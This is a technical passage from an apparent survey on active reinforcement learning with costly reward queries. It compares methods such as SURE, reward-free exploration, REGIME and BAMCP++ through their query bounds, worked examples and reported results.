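The medium maze has about two million transitions, so SURE needed roughly 4,000 labels and random choice about 45,000. IDRL came second in both mazes but did poorly on HalfCheetah, as it had in 2021. It needed 2.2% of the labels there to reach 80% of the full return, while random choice needed 0.36%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences in return being hard to estimate from complex data. SURE still outperformed random choice when they trained the policy with either of two other algorithms.

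They derive SURE from an upper bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the optimal one:

shortfall ≤ D + (2α/(1 − γ)) · √(average of σ² over the optimal policy's visits).

D depends only on the fixed dataset, and α sets the width of the reward model's confidence range. Labels can reduce only the second term. The optimal policy is unknown, so SURE uses ρ to estimate which states it visits.

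This bound increases with uncertainty about unavoidable state-actions, even though that uncertainty can't affect the choice of policy. Suppose a Late Fork has five forced steps followed by a choice, σ² is 1 everywhere at first, and a label in one state gives no information about the others. Ignoring discounting, the forced steps make up five sixths of the optimal policy's visits. Labels that remove all uncertainty at the fork give the agent all the information it needs to choose, but they lower the square root only from 1 to √(5/6), or 0.91. Removing all uncertainty on the forced steps instead lowers it to √(1/6), or 0.41, without helping the agent choose.

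One step in the proof inflates the bound by counting uncertainty about unavoidable state-actions. Zhang and colleagues split the shortfall into three terms. One is the amount by which the cautious reward model underestimates the optimal policy's return, and another subtracts the corresponding error for the learned policy. An unavoidable state-action adds equally to both errors, so its effect cancels. But the proof then replaces the subtracted error with zero, which is valid for an upper bound but removes the cancellation. If the proof kept both errors, uncertainty would count only at state-actions that the optimal policy visits more often than the learned one does.

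SURE's score has the same weakness, because forced steps lead to the targets and so can receive a high ρ. IDRL wouldn't query them unless they revealed something about other rewards. Labels on forced steps aren't always wasted in SURE, since the reward model can generalize from them to similar states. But the mazes and HalfCheetah offer a choice of action in almost every state, so these tests can't show how many labels SURE would waste in an environment like Late Fork.

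## Learning where actions lead without paying

An agent can recognise a forced step only if it knows where its actions lead. In active RL it can learn this without a query, because it always sees the next state. Krueger and colleagues identify this as the third feature, and it is why an optimal agent will sometimes learn about the transitions before the rewards.

Learning the transitions incurs no query cost, but it takes time, and the rewards the agent doesn't see still count. Suppose the doctors want to know how often patients on B need a night under observation, and the true figure is 30%. After they give B to 84 patients, their estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, without their paying for any evaluations. But if B's success rate is 0.2 lower than A's, they have lost 16.8 successes on average, worth as much as 33 evaluations at £5,000 each. A treatment with dangerous side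 effects would also harm patients during these trials.

### Five rooms and two ends

Suppose a building has five rooms in a row, each with two doors, and the agent doesn't know where any door leads. In the first four rooms, both doors open into the next room. In the fifth, one door leads to the left end of the building and the other to the right end, and the episode stops at either end. Each room and each end has its own reward, which the agent receives whichever door it takes. Nothing is random, so one query shows a reward exactly, and one try shows where a door leads. The query cost is 2.

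One agent queries every reward it hasn't yet seen. Another explores before querying, taking the left door in every room in the first episode and the right door in every room in the second. After these two episodes, it has tried all ten doors and has learned that policies differ only in how they end.

| | Query everything | Explore first |
|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | Left end, 6 queries | Left end, no queries |
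| Episode 2 | Right end, 1 query | Right end, no queries |
| Episode 3 | Better end | Left end, 1 query |
| Episode 4 | Better end | Right end, 1 query |
| Later episodes | Better end | Better end |
| Total query cost | 14 | 4 |
| Visits to the worse end | 1 | 2 |

Exploring first saves 10 in query costs but adds one blind visit to the worse end. It is the better plan if the two ends differ by less than 10.

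The extra visit is necessary because the agent must decide whether to query a reward before it sees what comes next. By the time it knows that the reward matters, it has moved on and has to go back to query it.

The agent can reduce this loss by letting the two phases overlap. When it reaches the right end in the second episode, it has already tried every door, so it can query there immediately. It then needs only one more trip to the left end, which loses reward only if the left end is the worse one. If each end is equally likely to be worse, the plan beats querying everything as long as the ends' rewards differ by less than 20.

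The agent could even query the left end in the first episode, guessing that the reward will matter. If the guess is right, it avoids the return trip, which saves half the difference between the ends on average. If both doors of the fifth room lead to the same place, the guess is wrong and the agent wastes 2. When the two cases are equally likely, the agent should wait if the ends differ by less than 4, and guess otherwise. Learning the transitions first is therefore best when the agent doubts that a reward matters and would lose little by coming back for it.

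### Exploring without any rewards

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied an extreme version of this idea. Their setting has two phases:

1. **Exploration.** For a number of episodes, the agent chooses policies and records the states and actions that follow. It sees no rewards.
2. **Planning.** Someone gives the agent a reward function, perhaps one designed to exploit gaps in its records. The agent must compute a good policy from the records alone, without taking another step.

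They proved that, with high probability, the agent's policy achieves a return within ε of the best possible. This guarantee holds for every reward function at once, so people can keep giving the agent new ones based on earlier results.

For each state and each step of the episode, the algorithm runs a standard reinforcement learning method on a made-up reward that is 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. This produces policies that reach the state about as reliably as any policy can. The agent then collects data by repeatedly picking a policy at random from the full set and following it. It estimates the transition function by counting how often each action in each state leads to each next state.

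Some states are too hard to reach often enough for the algorithm to learn about them, whatever policy it uses. It can ignore these states because they hardly affect any policy's return. With S states, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the cut-off for the probability of reaching a state is ε/(2SH²). For 100 states, ten steps and ε = 0.5, this is one in 40,000.

Ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the number of episodes is at most on the order of H⁵S²A/ε², where A is the number of actions. Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can give the same guarantee with fewer than about H²S²A/ε² episodes. An agent that knows the reward function in advance needs only about H²SA/ε² episodes, so with 100 states, preparing for any reward function takes roughly 100 times as much exploration.

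The extra factor of S arises because an action may lead to many different states. If there are 100 possible next states and the agent knows their values, it only has to estimate one number, the action's average result, but if the values could be anything, it has to estimate all 100 probabilities.

Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that about H³S²A/ε² episodes are necessary when the transition probabilities may change from one step to the next. An algorithm from 2021 already needed only about that many, so the proof settled how the requirement depends on H.

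### One unknown reward function is easier than all of them

An agent in active RL has only one reward function to discover, so it doesn't need a guarantee that covers every possible one. Jin and colleagues left open whether an agent could avoid the factor of S if the reward function was fixed beforehand but hidden during exploration.

Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) showed in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can explore without seeing rewards. Their algorithm, UCBZero, treats every reward as zero and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, so it keeps moving toward the least explored parts of the environment. Afterwards, the agent receives a sample of the reward for each recorded step. About H⁵SA·log N/ε² episodes are enough to find good policies for N separate tasks.

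For a single task, this bound matches that of the corresponding algorithm that observes rewards throughout and uses them to balance exploration with exploitation. Zhang, Ma and Singla infer that exploitation may not speed up learning at all, and is probably needed only to limit regret. Limiting regret matters a great deal in active RL, because every reward the agent earns while exploring counts towards its total.

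In *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Zhang (2026) considered an agent that knows M candidate reward functions in advance and must find a good policy for each. Running a separate algorithm for each candidate would multiply the number of episodes by M. Their agent instead picks a candidate at random in each episode, acts as if that candidate were the true reward function, and adds the transitions it sees to a shared record. It gradually favours the candidates for which its upper and lower estimates of the return are furthest apart.

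Leaving out constants and other logarithmic factors, the requirements are now:

| What the agent must be ready for | Episodes |
|---|---|
| One known reward function | H³SA/ε² |
| M known candidates | H³SA·log M/ε² |
| Any reward function | H³S²A/ε² |

Going from ten candidates to a thousand only triples the requirement. Ridel and Cohen had come close to the bound in the second row for small sets of reward functions, but their bound has an additional term of H⁴S²A/ε, which Chen and Zhang's does not. With 100 states and ten steps, this term is the larger one unless ε is below 0.001, which is very strict for a return of up to 10.

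An agent in active RL could use the second row if it could narrow the true reward function down to a list of candidates. It would explore for all of them without paying, then query only to find out which one is right.

Preparing for any reward function makes more sense when people may change their minds about what they want. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of clinical trial data, which researchers may later reanalyse for outcomes that nobody specified when they designed the trial.

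### Why the rewards become the expensive part

Jin and colleagues write that their results also apply when the agent has to learn the rewards from experience, because "learning the reward is typically not the statistical barrier to efficient RL". A good exploration strategy has to visit every important state-action pair many times anyway, and they point out that these visits are enough to learn its reward.

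A problem with 100 states and five actions has 500 mean rewards to learn but 50,000 transition probabilities. If rewards are free to see, data that is good enough for learning the transition probabilities is usually more than enough for learning the mean rewards.

In active RL, however, the agent sees the reward for a visit only if it pays the query cost c. Rewards are a small part of what the agent has to learn, but they are the only part it has to pay for. Suppose it explores for 10,000 episodes of ten steps each, making 100,000 visits. At c = 0.5, seeing every reward would cost 50,000. Even 25 queries for each of the 500 state-actions would cost 6,250.

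The claim can fail even without a query cost. Zhang, Ma and Singla point out that N tasks have N times as many rewards as one task but share the same transition function. If the agent sees only one noisy reward per task for each recorded step, no fixed amount of exploration is enough for an unlimited number of tasks.

### Kong and Yang's two phases

How few queries can an agent make if it explores first? Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, give an answer for rewards that a person can label as good or bad. Their agent first explores without rewards, much as UCBZero does, and keeps a pool of the state-actions it has visited. It then chooses which of them to ask about:

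1. Consider all the models of the person's answers that roughly agree with each other on the state-actions chosen so far.
2. Find the state-action in the pool on which two of these models disagree most, and add it to the list of questions.
3. When the list is long enough, send it to the person and fit a model to the answers.
4. Set each reward to 1 if the model gives "good" a probability above one half, and to 0 otherwise. Then plan with the recorded transitions.

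The agent doesn't use any answers while it draws up the list, so the person can deal with all the questions in one sitting.

The number of queries is on the order of H·dim²/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors. The term dim measures how complicated the person's answers can be. If the answers depend on a weighted sum of d features, dim is roughly d. The term Δ measures how reliable the person is. Someone who answers correctly at least 80% of the time has a Δ of 0.3, which is 0.8 minus the 0.5 expected from a coin toss.

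This formula includes neither the complexity of the transitions nor the target accuracy ε. As ε shrinks, the number of exploration episodes grows with 1/ε², but the number of queries stays the same. Kong and Yang note that standard algorithms need a number of reward observations that grows with both 1/ε² and the complexity of the transitions.

The result depends on three assumptions:

- The true reward of every state-action is either 0 or 1.
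- The person's answers are right with a probability of more than 1/2 + Δ for every state-action, including the difficult ones.
- The true pattern of answers belongs to a family of models that the agent knows in advance.

The first two explain why ε drops out. A majority vote of about 40 answers is enough to classify one reward with at most a 0.1% chance of error when Δ = 0.3, and about 1,400 are enough when Δ = 0.05. Once the agent has classified every reward correctly, its reward function contains no error, so more queries couldn't improve its policy. If a reward could be any number between 0 and 1, more queries could always improve the agent's estimate, so it would never finish. Kong and Yang can extend their method to rewards with several fixed levels, but not to arbitrary rewards.

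The third assumption matters because dim can be large. If 500 state-actions have unrelated rewards, dim is about 500 and the bound scales with its square, 250,000. Querying each state-action separately would take a number of queries that scales with only 500. The method saves queries when a few features explain most of the rewards.

In a small simulation, the agent needed about 70 queries to come within 0.02 of the best return, compared with about 200 when it didn't select its queries. In another test, with Δ = 0.05, it came within 0.01 after about 2,000 steps and 150 queries. At c = 0.5, those queries would cost 75, while querying at every step would cost 1,000. Much of this saving comes from not querying at every step, but the first comparison suggests that choosing queries well reduces their number by a factor of about three.

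Kong and Yang's agent can also query the reward for any state-action pair in its records. Under Krueger and colleagues' rules, it would first have to revisit that pair, as the agent in the five rooms had to return to the ends.

### REGIME and comparisons between episodes

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score either one. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) introduces REGIME, an algorithm for learning from such comparisons. It selects which attempts to compare before people make any comparisons.

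REGIME assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights. It also assumes that the probability of preferring the better of two episodes depends on the difference in their returns, x, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Explore without rewards until the estimated transition function is accurate enough.
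2. Use it to predict the total of each feature over an episode, for every policy under consideration.
3. Choose the two policies whose predicted totals differ most in directions that earlier pairs have covered least. Repeat this until there are enough pairs.
4. Run both policies in each pair and record the episodes.
5. Ask people to compare the two episodes in every pair.
6. Estimate the weights from their answers and compute the best policy.

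REGIME learns the transitions first because the third step needs an estimate of the transition function to compute how the predicted totals differ between two policies. If every state-action is its own feature, these totals are visit frequencies. An unavoidable state-action has the same frequency under both policies, so REGIME never selects a pair of policies to learn that state-action's reward.

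If we ignore the dependence on H and on the sizes of the features and weights, REGIME needs on the order of κ²d²/ε² comparisons, a number that doesn't depend on S or A, and about (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² pairs of episodes. An earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues needs the same number of episodes, but a person has to compare every pair.

The factor κ reflects how little information people's answers give when one episode is much better than the other. If nearly everyone prefers the first episode, the answers show that it is better but not by how much. When returns lie between 0 and r, κ is 2 + e^r + e^(−r), so it grows exponentially with r.

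This growth can remove most of the advantage. With 100 states, five actions and ten features, the exploration term S²Ad is 500,000. If returns are at most 1, κ²d² is about 2,600, so people compare only about 0.5% of the pairs. If returns can reach 5, κ²d² is about 2.3 million, and people compare more than 80% of them. Zhan and colleagues offer a variant in which people compare two actions in the same state by their long-run value. The exponent then depends on how much a single wrong action can reduce the return, which is often far less than the largest possible return.

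Unlike IDRL, REGIME fixes all its questions in advance, so some may be about policies that the first few answers would have eliminated. But nobody has to wait for the agent between questions, and many people can answer at the same time.

### Making the method practical

Searching for the best pair of policies in REGIME's third step is computationally intractable, even in environments with few states. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) replaces this search with a form of Thompson sampling. The agent samples reward weights, uses an ordinary reinforcement learning method to find a good policy for them, and compares an episode of this policy with one from the previous policy.

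The version designed purely for exploration needs about κd³/ε² comparisons. This is fewer than REGIME's bound when κ is larger than d, and more when κ is smaller. With ten features, the two bounds are equal at κ = 10, which corresponds to returns of up to about 2.

A second version lets the agent collect a batch of episode pairs before asking for any comparisons, then select the most informative pairs for people to compare in parallel. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with a program supplying the preferences, this version reached the highest return of the three variants tested, with far fewer comparisons.

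Neither version needs a separate phase that learns the whole transition function. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that practical reinforcement learning mostly relies on methods that improve a policy for a given reward, and they leave open whether reward-free exploration can replace them. The theory of exploring first is therefore well ahead of its use in large environments.

### When exploring first is a mistake

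A short horizon leaves too little time to benefit from exploration. In the five rooms, suppose the two ends differ by 1 and the agent has no idea which is better. If it picks one end and never queries, it loses 0.5 per episode on average. Exploring first loses 6 in total, 4 in query costs and 2 from the two visits to the worse end, while querying everything loses 15. With ten episodes, the agent should guess, since that loses only 5 on average. With thirteen or more, exploring first is the best of the three.

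Mistakes may also lose more than queries cost. If the ends differ by 50, exploring first loses 104, while querying everything loses only 64. The danger is greater in larger environments, because an agent that doesn't see rewards can't tell that it should avoid a harmful state. Jin and colleagues' algorithm is designed to reach every state. With 100 states, it directs one exploratory episode in a hundred at each state, including a trap. If each fall loses 100, then 10,000 episodes of exploration could lose up to 10,000 in the trap. An agent that paid 2 to query its first fall could avoid the rest.

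Where exploration is dangerous, it may be better to learn the rewards first. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes EARS, a method that does this without taking any steps in the environment. Language models first write a short list of features that might matter, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. EARS then makes up outcomes by drawing random values for these features, and collects judgments about which of two outcomes is preferable.

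Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulated tasks in pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway driving. Its reward functions came closer to the true reward function's ranking of episodes than reward functions that a language model wrote directly, and EARS matched or outperformed methods that learned from real episodes. A program or a language model supplied the preferences. Many of the imagined outcomes may be physically impossible, so some questions concern trade-offs that the agent will never face. If the agent knew the transitions, those questions could be avoided, but in these tasks people might get hurt while it was learning.

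The agent may also not need to know most of the transitions to behave well. Suppose no reward can exceed 1, and the agent starts in a room where it can stay and receive 1 at every step. A single query shows that it can't do better anywhere else, so it has no reason to find out where the doors lead. An agent that explored before querying would go through the whole building before discovering this. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) mentions the same risk for agents that seek novelty, since a highly exploratory policy may take longer to find rewards when seeking novelty leads away from the task.

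An agent can avoid a separate exploration phase by learning the transitions and the rewards together. In *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun (2023) give an algorithm that aims for a high return from the start and adds random noise to its estimates to keep exploring. In each round, it runs its latest policy and the previous one, then draws pairs of reward functions from its current beliefs and measures how much each pair disagrees about the difference in total reward between the two episodes. It asks a person to compare the episodes only if the average disagreement is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of queries but increases regret, and Wu and Sun proved that their algorithm's trade-off between the two is close to the best possible.

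## Planning that weighs all three features together

Schulze and Evans replace fixed rules for exploring and querying with a single planning problem, in which the agent's beliefs are part of the state. Under fixed rules, an agent that always explores first can wait too long to query, and one that queries everything a set number of times wastes queries on rewards that don't matter.

### Beliefs as part of the state

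Doctors who have seen treatment B succeed eight times out of ten should treat the next patient differently from doctors who have never tried it, even if the patient is the same. The best action therefore depends on both the state and the doctors' beliefs. A decision process whose states include the agent's beliefs is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process.

The agent starts with a prior belief about the rewards and transitions and updates it by Bayes' rule. It can therefore calculate in advance how likely each observation is and how that observation would change its beliefs. This makes the enlarged problem an ordinary planning problem with known transition probabilities, although the agent doesn't know the true environment.

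Schulze and Evans adapt this to active RL by giving each action two versions, one with a query and one without. When the agent acts without a query, it doesn't see the reward, so its beliefs about rewards stay the same, but it still uses the next state to update its beliefs about transitions. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) warns that treating an unseen reward as zero can lead to poor policies.

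Write V(s, b) for the highest return the agent can expect from state s with beliefs b. Then

V(s, b) = maximum over a and q of [R_b(s, a) − c·q + expected value of V(s′, b′)].

Here R_b(s, a) is the reward the agent expects from action a, and q is 1 if it queries and 0 if it doesn't. s′ is the next state, b′ is the updated beliefs, and V(s′, b′) is the value with one fewer step remaining.

All three features follow from this equation. In a bandit, a blind pull doesn't change b, so the last term is the same for every arm, and the best arm to pull blind is always the one with the highest expected reward. Querying an unavoidable reward leaves the last term unchanged, so it only subtracts c. Since b′ includes what the agent learns from s′, the value of a blind action includes the value of better-directed queries later.

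The equation also covers exceptions, such as an unavoidable reward that is worth querying because it reveals something about other rewards. But the resulting plan is optimal only on average over the environments in the prior, so an agent that starts out certain that B is useless will never query it.

### Why exact planning is impractical

Schulze and Evans tested planning on a bandit with two arms that either succeed or fail, with c = 0.5. Their agent initially expects each arm to succeed half the time. After s successes and f failures, it expects a success rate of (s + 0.5)/(s + f + 1), so one success raises the estimate to 75% and one failure lowers it to 25%.

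Suppose this agent makes a single query. It stays with the arm after a success and switches after a failure to the other arm, which still has an estimate of 50%. It then expects 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625 per round, compared with 0.5 without the query. The gain of 0.125 per round adds up to more than the query cost if at least five rounds remain.

A longer plan has to allow for every possible record of successes and failures. As Krueger and colleagues note, K arms and n rounds give on the order of n^(2K) belief states. With 10,000 rounds, each extra arm multiplies that number by 100 million.

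Planning is even harder in decision processes. With five states, three actions and rewards of 0 or 1, a blind action can have five outcomes and a queried action ten. The agent must therefore consider up to 3 × 5 + 3 × 10 = 45 branches at each step, or about 4 million possible histories after four steps. Some of these histories lead to the same beliefs, but the number of distinct beliefs still becomes unmanageable.

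### How BAMCP searches

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, introduced an approximate method called BAMCP, short for Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning. It builds a tree of possible futures by simulating many of them. Before each real action, the version for active RL repeats these steps:

1. Draw one environment at random from the agent's current beliefs.
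2. Simulate the agent in that environment. At each point already in the tree, choose the option with the highest average return so far plus a bonus for options that the search has rarely tried.
3. On reaching a new point, add it to the tree and finish the simulation with a simple policy. This last part is called a rollout.
4. Add up the rewards, subtract the query costs, and use the total to update the averages along the path.

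When time runs out, the agent takes the option with the highest average. An action with a query splits the tree by the reward the agent would see, while an action without a query splits it only by the next state, though its reward still counts towards the total.

BAMCP never applies Bayes' rule inside a simulation, because grouping the simulations by what the agent observes has the same effect. Suppose the success rate of B is equally likely to be 80% or 20%, and 1,000 simulations query B. About 500 simulations use each rate, producing about 400 successes at the 80% rate and 100 at the 20% rate. About 80% of the simulations with a success therefore come from the higher-rate case, which is the probability Bayes' rule gives. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this works only if the simulated agent chooses its actions without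 knowing which environment the search has drawn.

Guez and colleagues proved that BAMCP's choices approach the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows. BAMCP outperformed earlier Bayesian methods on standard tests of ordinary reinforcement learning. In one maze it earned 965, compared with 818 for the next best method. Schulze and Evans showed that the guarantee also holds in active RL, but in practice their version of BAMCP hardly ever queried.

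### The vicious circle

BAMCP's rollouts follow a Q-learner trained on the agent's real experience. In active RL, this produces a vicious circle:

- The Q-learner can learn about rewards only if the real agent queries.
- The real agent queries only if simulated queries lead to higher returns.
- Simulated queries lead to higher returns only if the simulated agent uses the results, and an untrained Q-learner doesn't.

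In an example from Schulze and Evans, a simulated arm gives a large reward ten times out of ten, but the rollout is still just as likely to choose the other arm.

In the two-arm bandit with 15 rounds, an agent that never queries expects a total of 7.5. If it queries once and then chooses at random, it expects 7.0, so the query seems to lower the total by 0.5. If it uses the result to choose in the other 14 rounds, it expects 14 × 0.625 = 8.75.

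The search can discover this in the part of the future that the tree already covers, because there it learns which option is better after each result. But each round of good play adds only 0.125 to the estimate, so the simulated agent has to choose well for five rounds after the query before querying looks better than never querying. The search also runs most of its simulations on options that look better, so the tree below the query grows slowly.

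The same weakness appears when rewards are free to see. Schulze and Evans ran BAMCP on the Double-Loop, a problem with two loops of equal length in which the best policy is to complete the left one. The agent knew the rewards but not the transitions. BAMCP did very well with loops of length 4, but its performance fell rapidly as the loops got longer, until it was no better than a simple Q-learner. A better loop is worth finding because the agent can go round it many times, but BAMCP's simulations rarely included these repeated trips.

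*Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pokharel, 2024) describes a similar failure in POMCP, the tree search from which BAMCP takes its sampling method. POMCP ignores useful observations when a long time passes before the agent can act on them. Pokharel added a term based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to the rule that decides which options to simulate. The modified search did much better than the original on a test problem set in a hallway.

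### Two repairs in BAMCP++

Schulze and Evans made two changes to BAMCP and called the result BAMCP++.

**Delayed tree expansion.** BAMCP++ collects several rollouts from a new point in the tree before using them to decide which options to simulate further. This reduces the risk of dismissing a query after a few unlucky simulations. In the two-arm bandit, the total from 14 rounds of random play has a standard deviation of nearly 4, about three times the 1.25 that a well-used query adds. Averaging 25 rollouts reduces this to about 0.8.

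However, averaging over more rollouts can't break the vicious circle if the simulated agent ignores the result of its query. It only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value, 7.0.

BAMCP++ gives each simulation its own Q-learner, which starts as a copy of the one trained on real experience and also learns from the rewards that the simulated agent queries. After ten successes from one simulated arm, the rollout favours that arm, so the simulated query leads to a higher return. The learner updates only on queried rewards. If it also learned from pulls without a query, the planner would wrongly assume that the real agent can see rewards without querying them.

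Rollouts that include learning take longer to compute, so the search can run fewer of them in the same time. The guarantee still holds because, with enough simulations, the tree covers every possible future and the rollouts no longer affect the result.

### Results on bandits and Late Fork

In 2018, Schulze and Evans compared the two algorithms on arms with success rates of 20% and 80%. Each algorithm ran 200,000 simulations per decision, and the number of rounds varied up to 40. One benchmark was the reward of an agent that already knows the better arm and never queries, and the other was that reward minus the cost of three queries. For 40 rounds, these benchmarks are 32 and 30.5, while random choice gives 20.

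BAMCP++ was mostly close to the benchmark with three queries, while BAMCP was closer to random choice. BAMCP almost never queried with 30 rounds and had a low probability of querying with 50, although an optimal agent would certainly query in the first few rounds in both cases.

BAMCP++ still queried too little when the horizon was 15 rounds or less. An optimal agent would query with 12 rounds, for example, but even with 15 rounds and 100,000 simulations, the search wrongly preferred not to query on the first round. Schulze and Evans explain that a query is worthwhile only if the agent plays almost perfectly afterwards, and most simulated futures that begin with a query contain mistakes. The true difference between querying and not querying on the first round is also small, because the agent can still query on the next round, and this delay loses only 0.125 for a plan with one query.

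The paper doesn't compare BAMCP++ with the exact optimal plan, which it describes as hard to compute. That is true for long horizons, but two arms and 40 rounds give only about 136,000 combinations of successes and failures. A computer could work through all of them, and the comparison would have shown how much of the remaining shortfall came from the search.

They also tested BAMCP++ on a short Late Fork, with two forced steps and then a choice between two actions. In one version the agent knew the transitions, and in the other it knew which actions each state offered but not where they led. BAMCP++ came close to the best possible return when it had more than 17 episodes. With 20 episodes, its probability of querying alternated between zero on the forced steps and a positive value at the fork. This pattern came from the simulations alone, without any programmed rule about unavoidable state-actions.

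These tests provide little evidence about the third feature, learning the transitions before querying. Krueger and colleagues stated it in 2016, but all their experiments used known transitions, so they couldn't test it. Even with unknown transitions, the agent in Late Fork can recognise the forced steps from the start, so it has little reason to explore before it queries. Schulze and Evans also used larger random problems with unknown transitions, where exploring first might help. They report returns and query counts for these problems, but not whether the agent delayed its queries until it knew the transitions.

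### When a fixed number of queries did better

The larger tests included 25 random problems, each with five states and three actions, and longer versions of Late Fork and Early Fork. Schulze and Evans compared BAMCP++ with two Q-learners, one that queried each state-action pair on its first N visits and one that used a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic to decide when to query. The query cost was 0.5 throughout, and the table shows average returns after subtracting query costs. "Late4-50" means a Late Fork of size 4 with 50 episodes.

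| Problem | BAMCP++ | First N visits | Mind-changing heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems | **60.2** | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late4-30 | **28.2** | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Late5-30 | **27.4** | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Early4-30 | **25.9** | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| Early5-30 | **23.8** | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Late4-50 | 45.2 | **46.3** | 41.7 |
| Late5-50 | 43.5 | **45.2** | 42.1 |
| Early4-50 | 41.2 | **43.2** | 40.1 |
| Early5-50 | 32.9 | **42.9** | 39.3 |

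BAMCP++ did best on the random problems and on all the Fork problems with 30 episodes, though its lead on Early5-30 was negligible. With 50 episodes, the fixed rule of querying each state-action pair N times always did better than BAMCP++. The largest difference was on Early5-50, where BAMCP++ earned 66% of the maximum and the fixed rule earned 86%.

Schulze and Evans attribute the decline to the size of the search. Early5-50 has ten states and 250 steps, so its tree of possible futures is much larger than the tree for Late4-30. BAMCP++ used 200,000 simulations per step on both, so it was less likely to find the best ways to explore in Early5-50. The two simpler methods don't have this problem. They query everything at first, and a longer horizon gives them more time to benefit from what they learn.

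The fixed rule also suited these tests because every reward was 0 or 1, which limits how noisy it can be, and the best actions were rarely almost tied. A value of N chosen on the random problems therefore worked well on the others. Schulze and Evans point out that a single N would fail if some rewards had a variance of 1 and others a variance of 1,000. An agent would need 1,000 times as many queries to estimate the noisier rewards equally well.

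The scores suggest that N was just 1. A Late Fork of size 4 has four forced steps and two actions at the fork. The maximum return over 50 episodes is 50, so two queries for each of these six state-actions would leave at most 44, less than the reported 46.3. One query for each would leave at most 47. Ignoring the forced steps therefore saved BAMCP++ only 4 × 0.5 = 2, which wasn't enough to make up for its planning errors. Skipping unavoidable state-actions would help more if rewards were noisy and each required many queries.

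But the fixed rule was much less reliable. On Late4-50, its returns had a standard deviation of 7.6, compared with 0.7 for BAMCP++. Its average return was 46.3 out of a maximum of 50, so a spread this large means that some runs did very badly, probably because a single misleading reward led the agent to choose the wrong action.

BAMCP++'s success on the random problems also needs some qualification, because its prior was the same distribution that Schulze and Evans used to generate them. A designer usually couldn't know that distribution. But Schulze and Evans also tuned the mind-changing heuristic separately for each row of the table, because it did so poorly with fixed settings, and it still performed worse than BAMCP++ in every row but one.

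### Later planners

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) applies tree search to a closely related bandit. In its main example, a program recommends conferences to a student. It sees what type of paper each recommendation produces, but not how useful the paper is. Instead of making a recommendation, it can spend a round asking a professor to compare two types of paper. The program learns what each conference tends to produce without asking, as an agent in active RL does with transitions, and needs to spend rounds on questions only to learn how useful each type of paper is.

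Freedman and colleagues compared three kinds of rollout. Two chose at random, and the third always pulled the arm that looked best under the simulated agent's current beliefs. The third worked best, which supports Schulze and Evans's diagnosis that the simulated agent has to use what it learns.

Their planner also earned more than programs that explored for a fixed 50, 100 or 200 rounds. This is weaker evidence against fixed schedules than it appears, because those programs always consulted a very unreliable professor. Under the paper's model, this professor would prefer a paper type worth 8 to one worth 1 only about 52% of the time. In a second example, about testing vaccines, the planner found the most effective vaccine, but a program that picked vaccines at random and never paid for a test earned slightly more on average.

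In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used approximate beliefs to plan in a simulated health app. Each day, the agent decides whether to suggest a walk and whether to send a survey about the user's commitment to being active. This commitment is the reward, and it also affects how well a suggestion works. A survey can make the user less responsive later, but it carries no fixed penalty.

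Gao and colleagues represented the agent's beliefs as a set of weighted guesses and updated them with each day's data. In simulations based on 42 users, their agent did much better than always or never sending surveys when surveys were slightly harmful and the best suggestion depended on the user's commitment. When commitment hardly affected the best suggestion, never sending surveys was better. The agent had to learn how harmful surveys were, while an active RL agent knows the query cost from the start.

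Deep learning can also approximate the optimal plan. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on many sampled environments so that it learns to act based on what it has seen so far. A planner then simulates possible futures to improve the network's choices. Because these choices depend on the history, a simulated observation can change what the agent does next, unlike in BAMCP's rollouts. More planning per step made learning more efficient in tests that included a grid world with uncertain rewards. However, the agent saw its rewards without paying a query cost. Applying the method to active RL would require adding the blank observation and two versions of each action, and the network would have to learn when a query is worth its cost.

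Other work tries to reduce the computation that search requires. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) introduces VOIMCP, a tree search that runs fewer simulations that use an observation when the observation's estimated value is low. This lets it search further ahead, which would have helped BAMCP++ on Early5-50. But the method relies on early estimates of an observation's value. In active RL, those estimates tend to be too low for queries, so the search could fall back into BAMCP's vicious circle.

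## Settings in which the three features change

In active RL, an agent can always pay to see the reward of the action it has just taken, and it always sees the next state for free. Real feedback often doesn't work this way. The person who judges the results may be unavailable, a sensor may cover only half a building, or people may find it easier to compare two results than to score one. Such changes can strengthen, weaken or reverse the three features.

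### When a separate process controls what the agent sees

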